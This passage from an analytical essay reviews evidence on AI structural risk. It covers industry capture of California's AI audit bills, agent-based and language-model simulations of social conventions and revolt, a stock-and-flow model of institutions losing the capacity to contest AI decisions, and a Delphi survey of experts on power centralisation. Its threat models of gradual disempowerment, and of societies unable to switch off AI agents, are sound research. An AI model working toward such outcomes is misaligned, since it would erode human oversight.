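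One test of these explanations is whether the companies also support rules that would cost them more. The Assembly committee reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly backed an Illinois bill that requires annual independent audits. The bill applies to developers of large models with revenue above $500 million, so it would burden both companies but not small competitors. In June 2026 Anthropic also proposed compulsory testing for the most powerful models. It suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, which is closer to the Gujarat reform than California's law is. These positions count against the idea that the two companies wanted to keep audits voluntary or keep out newcomers. But they are public statements, and a company can support a bill openly while its trade association works to weaken it.

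On this evidence, SB 813 does not meet the standard for capture. Documents released later could change that, for example emails showing that a company secured the commission's removal in return for its support. If most of the auditors the state chooses depend on one or two AI companies for their income, the case for capture will also be stronger than it was when the bill passed.

Early versions of three other Californian bills required independent audits, but legislators dropped the requirement from each: SB 53, on the most advanced AI models, SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 503, on AI in health care. The Assembly committee attributed such failures mainly to the lack of a framework for auditors. It may have been right, but it took this explanation from the letter from the business groups, which opposed AB 1405. Someone who studied only these bills could reasonably suspect corrosive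 capture.

Yet on 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. Despite opposition led by the Chamber of Commerce, he later signed SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. He also ordered officials to carry out parts of the audit laws about a year early and to consider placing auditors inside leading AI companies.

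Researchers would have to study many rules together to find a gradual tilt towards industry. Jason and Susan Yackee did this for American federal agencies in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), using more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 public comments. The agencies tended to change their final rules in the direction that business commenters wanted, but not in the direction that other groups wanted. A similar study could compare every draft of California's AI bills with the letters that companies, unions and consumer groups sent about them. It might reveal a tilt that no single bill would prove. The researchers would still have to show that the changes were bad for the public before calling the tilt capture, since business groups are sometimes right that a rule is badly drafted.

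## Simulations and expert judgement about whole societies

A study of many bills could reveal that legislation has already shifted towards industry, but not how that shift would combine over thirty years with less powerful workers, changed values and less respected courts. Researchers can't test this on a real country, so they simulate it on a computer or ask experts what they expect.

Simulation also lets multi-agent researchers avoid some of the limits of game theory. A game theorist usually looks for an equilibrium, which is hard to find when thousands of different agents keep adapting to one another. A researcher who simulates the same agents only has to specify how each one behaves, run the program and observe the results. This doesn't require the agents to be rational or their society to reach an equilibrium.

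### Growing a revolt from individual choices

An agent-based model has agents, an environment, a rule for updating what each agent does, and an outcome that the researcher measures. In *Modeling Civil Violence* (2002), Joshua Epstein built one about legitimacy. His agents are citizens and police officers. They move around a grid and see only the squares near them. The update rule determines when a citizen rebels, which happens if

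H(1 − L) − R × P > 0.1.

H is the citizen's hardship and R is how much the citizen dislikes risk, and both vary from person to person. L is the government's legitimacy, which is the same for everyone, and P is the citizen's estimate of the chance of arrest. All four lie between 0 and 1. The measured outcome is how many people are in open rebellion at each moment.

P, a citizen's estimated chance of arrest, falls as more people nearby rebel. With one officer nearby, it is 0.9 for a lone rebel and 0.44 for each of four rebels. Suppose the government's legitimacy, L, is 0.7, and a citizen has a hardship of 0.8 and a risk aversion of 0.3. Her grievance is 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24. If she would be the only rebel, subtracting her risk gives 0.24 − 0.27 = −0.03, so she stays quiet. If she would be the fourth, it gives 0.24 − 0.13 = 0.11, so she joins in. Revolts therefore come in bursts, although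 no rule in the program specifies them.

When Epstein suddenly cut legitimacy from 0.9 to 0.7, a revolt broke out. A larger fall in small steps did not cause one, because the police arrested the angriest citizens one at a time, before there were enough of them to protect one another. If real societies behave like this, a large but slow loss of legitimacy might cause no visible unrest. The simulation generates the bursts of rebellion, but Epstein sets the level of legitimacy by hand, so the model cannot show whether unexplained decisions by AI would reduce it.

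### Societies of language models

All of Epstein's citizens follow one formula. More recently, researchers have used language models as the agents. One of the best-known tools is Concordia, a software library that Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind released in 2023. Each agent stores memories in ordinary language. To choose an action, it can retrieve the relevant memories and have the model answer three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what such a person would do there.

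A separate program called the game master, named after the referee in a tabletop role-playing game, runs the environment. If one agent writes that it refuses to leave its flat after losing in court, the game master decides whether bailiffs arrive and what the neighbours see. The agents add what they observed to their memories, and the next turn begins. At the end, the researcher might count how many tenants obeyed the court or interview the agents about it.

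Such agents need no payoffs and no list of permitted actions, so two of the objections to standard games do not apply to them. However, the researcher no longer knows the update rule, because it is encoded somewhere in the language model's billions of parameters.

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli used a much simpler set-up. In their basic experiment, 24 copies of one large language model (LLM) met in random pairs. Each copy picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing its partner's choice. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. Each copy remembered only its own last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. With each of the four models tested, the whole population came to use the same letter.

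Some letters won more often than others, even when a single agent with no history showed no preference between them. A small difference in how agents react to a mismatch can cause this. Suppose half the agents start with A and half with B, and those that match keep their letter. After a mismatch, an agent that chose A keeps it 60 per cent of the time, while an agent that chose B switches to A 50 per cent of the time. A's average share among mismatched agents then rises from 50 to 55 per cent. If p is A's share of the population, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of agents are in mismatched pairs, so each round adds 0.1p(1 − p) to p. A's share reaches 73 per cent after ten rounds and keeps rising.

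Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a different letter. Once these agents made up a large enough share of the population, the rest switched to that letter. The share needed ranged from about 2 per cent to about two-thirds, depending on the model.

The experiment matters for cultural drift because it suggests that an auditor could find no bias in one copy of an assistant and still miss a bias that appears when many copies interact. The shared convention, its direction and the tipping point all emerged from the agents' interactions. However, the researchers built in a reward for agreeing and used letters that the agents had no reason to care about. The experiment also included no people, who do have reasons to care about honesty or how to raise a child.

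Simulations that come closer to modelling bargaining leverage and state capture depend more on the designer's choices. *EconAgent* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) has 100 language-model agents that decide each month how much to work and spend. It reproduced familiar economic patterns, such as lower inflation when unemployment is higher. But a fixed formula adjusts wages to the gap between supply and demand, and no employer can threaten to replace anybody, so the simulation cannot show workers losing leverage.

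In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera placed agents in the video game Minecraft under a law that taxed a fifth of their goods. Twenty-five taxpayers could vote on amendments, while three other agents campaigned for or against the tax. The law tended to move in the direction of the campaign, so the agents changed their own rules. But Altera had written the voting procedure and told the campaigners which side to take. The simulation also lacked the feedback loop that makes capture hard to reverse, in which winning one vote makes the winners richer and so better able to win the next.

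### Whether simulated people behave like real ones

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg (2025) reviewed this work in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* Many of the studies they examined relied entirely on someone's impression that the agents were believable. Even the most rigorous did not adequately show that the simulation behaved like the social system it represented. Larooij and Törnberg expect language models to make the old problems of agent-based modelling worse, because nobody can see why an agent acted as it did.

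One of those old problems is calibration, which means setting the model's numbers to match the real world. Suppose 100 people will each defy a court once enough others have done so. One defies it regardless, the next needs one other person to go first, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up defying the court. Now suppose the second person needs two others instead of one. The first person defies the court and nobody follows. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his example. No realistic survey could detect such a small difference between the two populations.

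The example also shows that a simulation can describe the average person accurately but still misrepresent the society. Language models are particularly prone to this. When James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer survey questions as various Americans, its average answers were close to those of real respondents, but its answers varied too little. Small changes to the prompt altered the results, as did asking the same questions a few months later. Cobben and colleagues found that models defect far more often in a Prisoner's Dilemma without a story, which suggests the same sensitivity.

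Language models are also trained on a great deal of social science. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), agents that began by robbing one another came to accept a single ruler, much as Thomas Hobbes argued that people would. This result may have emerged from the agents' interactions, or the model may have been reproducing a familiar story from its training data. A simulation of gradual disempowerment would raise the same doubt, since newer models have probably been trained on papers that predict it.

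Barrie and Törnberg (2025) made this objection to the letter experiment. They showed that the models could recognise the coordination game and recall how it usually ends, and concluded that the results could not be distinguished from memorisation. Ashery and colleagues replied that contamination is a real concern but does not rule out studying how such populations organise themselves, and that the dynamics differed from model to model. The reply is persuasive about the details, because a model's training data may include the fact that players of this game converge, but is unlikely to include which letter wins or how many dissenters can overturn the convention. The objection is stronger against the finding that a convention forms at all.

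Other researchers have tried to answer the doubts about validity with data. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model the transcripts. The resulting agents predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is good evidence about what people would say now, but the study did not test how they would change after twenty years with AI, and there are no real answers from that future to compare with.

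Epstein offered a different defence of simulation in *Why Model?* (2008), arguing that models can expose hidden assumptions and suggest what data to collect, as well as make predictions. His own model does this well, since anyone can change L and trace what follows. Language-model simulations are harder to defend this way, because a surprising result may come from the social process or from a quirk of the language model.

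### Stocks, flows and feedback loops

System dynamics, which the engineer Jay Forrester developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s, starts with stocks and flows rather than agents. Stocks are quantities that build up or run down, and flows change them. For example, a ministry's experienced officials are a stock that training increases and retirement reduces. A feedback loop arises when a stock affects its own flows. If experienced officials train the new ones, a shortage of them reduces training, which makes the shortage worse. The modeller can describe this loop without specifying what any official wants.

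Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, gives a reason to approach structural risk this way. He observes that researchers worry about a society relying too heavily on an AI system, but pay less attention to the chain of events that made it dependent. Interactions within a complex system can have effects that are hard to deduce from its starting conditions. He notes that researchers favour simulation for quantitative analysis of such systems.

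*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies a stock model to governments that deal with visible crises and neglect slow dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems make this worse when they select information by how much attention it attracts. Governments spend on emergencies, and human deliberation starts to seem too slow, so they delegate more decisions to AI. Officials then lose the practice they need to question those decisions, while the AI systems keep applying values they were given years earlier.

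The central stock is C, the human capacity to contest and change what AI recommends. Each year it becomes

C(next) = C × (1 − δD − α),

where D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI. The term α applies only when human capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. With complete delegation and no use of human judgement, capacity therefore shrinks by 17 per cent a year, and about 6 per cent of it is left after 15 years. Delegation in turn rises as capacity falls.

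In his baseline simulation, capacity falls below the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as public registers for challenging decisions, delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for prevention delay it to about 38. Capacity recovers only with a full redesign of institutions, which adds compulsory human deliberation, public forums on values, and barriers between economic and political power.

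The decline is built into the equation, because nothing in it can make C rise. If hiring and training restored a tenth of full capacity each year, C would settle at about 59 per cent of its full level even under complete delegation. The equation also cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports for the full redesign, so that result must depend on an assumption outside it. He tests slower and faster rates of loss and finds a point of no return in every case, after 8 to 50 years. These tests show how much the timing depends on the rates, but they are a weak test of whether the decline would happen, since every version leaves out recovery. He also concedes that he treats the attention-grabbing effect of AI as an outside input, although real politicians and companies would stir up outrage on purpose.

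The paper's numbers have little support. For the claim that unused skills fade by 10 to 20 per cent a month, it cites a psychology article titled *No Temporal Decay in Verbal Short-Term Memory*. The paper also tests its model against American federal spending and finds that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion (86 per cent of the total) in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. The 2007 figures imply a total budget of about $174 billion, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year, so the percentages may refer only to the programmes that the paper classified. Most of the period also came before governments could have delegated much to AI.

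Economists made similar complaints about Forrester. In 1971 he published a model of the whole world in which population and living standards eventually fall. William Nordhaus replied in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973) that Forrester had hardly tested his assumptions against evidence, and that the results changed greatly under other plausible assumptions, such as continuing technical progress. A stock model can still help researchers find which missing flow would change the outcome. In Sahoo's case, that flow is the rate at which institutions can rebuild expertise. Researchers could measure it in offices that have already automated their work.

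Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, offers a way to sort the causes of structural risk before they are quantified. He divides them into pre-existing structural causes, causes within the AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. For a benefits office, a shrinking budget would be a structural cause, a program that gives no usable reasons would be an AI cause, and the loss of reviewers as appeals dwindle would be part of a harmful loop. Kilian treats accidents and misuse as connected parts of the same larger system, so his framework covers both the engineers who switched off the Uber car's brake and the pressure on them.

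He proposes that researchers map, simulate and "game" these dynamics, mainly to prepare policymakers and national security officials. Gaming here usually means an exercise in which people play governments or companies, and it requires no payoff table. Mapping can begin with a list of uncertain factors, such as whether several suppliers compete and whether people keep a right to human review. Researchers then combine the possible states of each factor and remove contradictory combinations. Ten factors with three states each give 59,049 combinations, so they have to choose a few to study. This method can uncover a future that nobody had considered, but it does not show how likely that future is.

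### What 272 experts expect

When researchers lack data and reliable models, they can ask experts. A Delphi study asks them anonymously over several rounds, and after each round the experts see one another's answers and reasons and may change their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. The study covered 24 risks over the five years to 2030, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

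For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a future in which governments and companies carry on as now, and once for a future in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

Power centralisation, here meaning that AI concentrates power and resources in a few groups, came fourth, with an average severity of 3.47 out of 5. The top three risks were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks, at 3.49. On average, experts gave power centralisation an 18 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm under current practice and 11 per cent with pragmatic efforts. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5 per cent included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent.

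Loss of human agency and multi-agent risks were both outside the top five for severity. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from each at between 5 and 10 per cent, assuming pragmatic efforts. These lower ratings may partly reflect the five-year limit, which suits a cyberattack better than a slow change. One expert chose loss of agency as a top concern because the next five years might be the only chance to prevent a disaster that comes later.

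The definition of catastrophe also makes the percentages hard to interpret. It includes a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion, and the collapse of democracy worldwide. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 a year lost a year's work, that would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may find them easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change.

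The study lists multi-agent risks under failures of AI systems, next to misalignment and lack of transparency. It puts power centralisation, unemployment and governance failure under socioeconomic harm, and it puts loss of agency under human-computer interaction. The extended abstract by Shah and colleagues instead defines structural risks by their multi-agent dynamics. None of the study's 24 categories is specifically about legitimacy or state capture, and value drift appears mainly as culture becoming more uniform.

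However, these categories came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, not from the experts, so the separation is not a finding about which risks cause others. Some experts connected the risks in their comments. One suspected that millions of interacting AI agents could be a main route to the loss of human agency, because society would come to depend on a system it could not follow or switch off. Another called multi-agent systems more a catalyst for other risks than a risk of their own.

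In judging severity, the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Saeri and colleagues name power centralisation among the risks with more disagreement. The average of 18 per cent has a margin of error from 12.1 to 24.8. That range shows how much the average might change with a different selection of similar experts, but not how far all of them might be from the truth.

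Agreement is good evidence only if people reach their views separately. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of r with one another, their average is about as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. About 80 members of the panel said they knew about power centralisation. If r were 0.2, an invented but modest figure, they would be worth fewer than five independent experts. People who study AI risk read many of the same papers, and a Delphi study deliberately shows them one another's answers. They may also be more worried than other people to begin with. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

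The panel's judgements are more useful for comparing risks than for forecasting them. When experts assumed pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competition between developers fell by 10 percentage points, to 7 per cent, but their estimate for power centralisation was still 11 per cent. They said this was partly because the companies that build AI are also best placed to collect its benefits. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that such problems may require competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on models. The survey did not cover whether those measures would work.

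The experts' written reasons also vary in quality. One expert justified a high rating for power centralisation by claiming that the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, had roughly quadrupled in five years to 38 per cent. Their share was already more than a quarter in 2020, so power may still be concentrating, but much more slowly than that expert believed.
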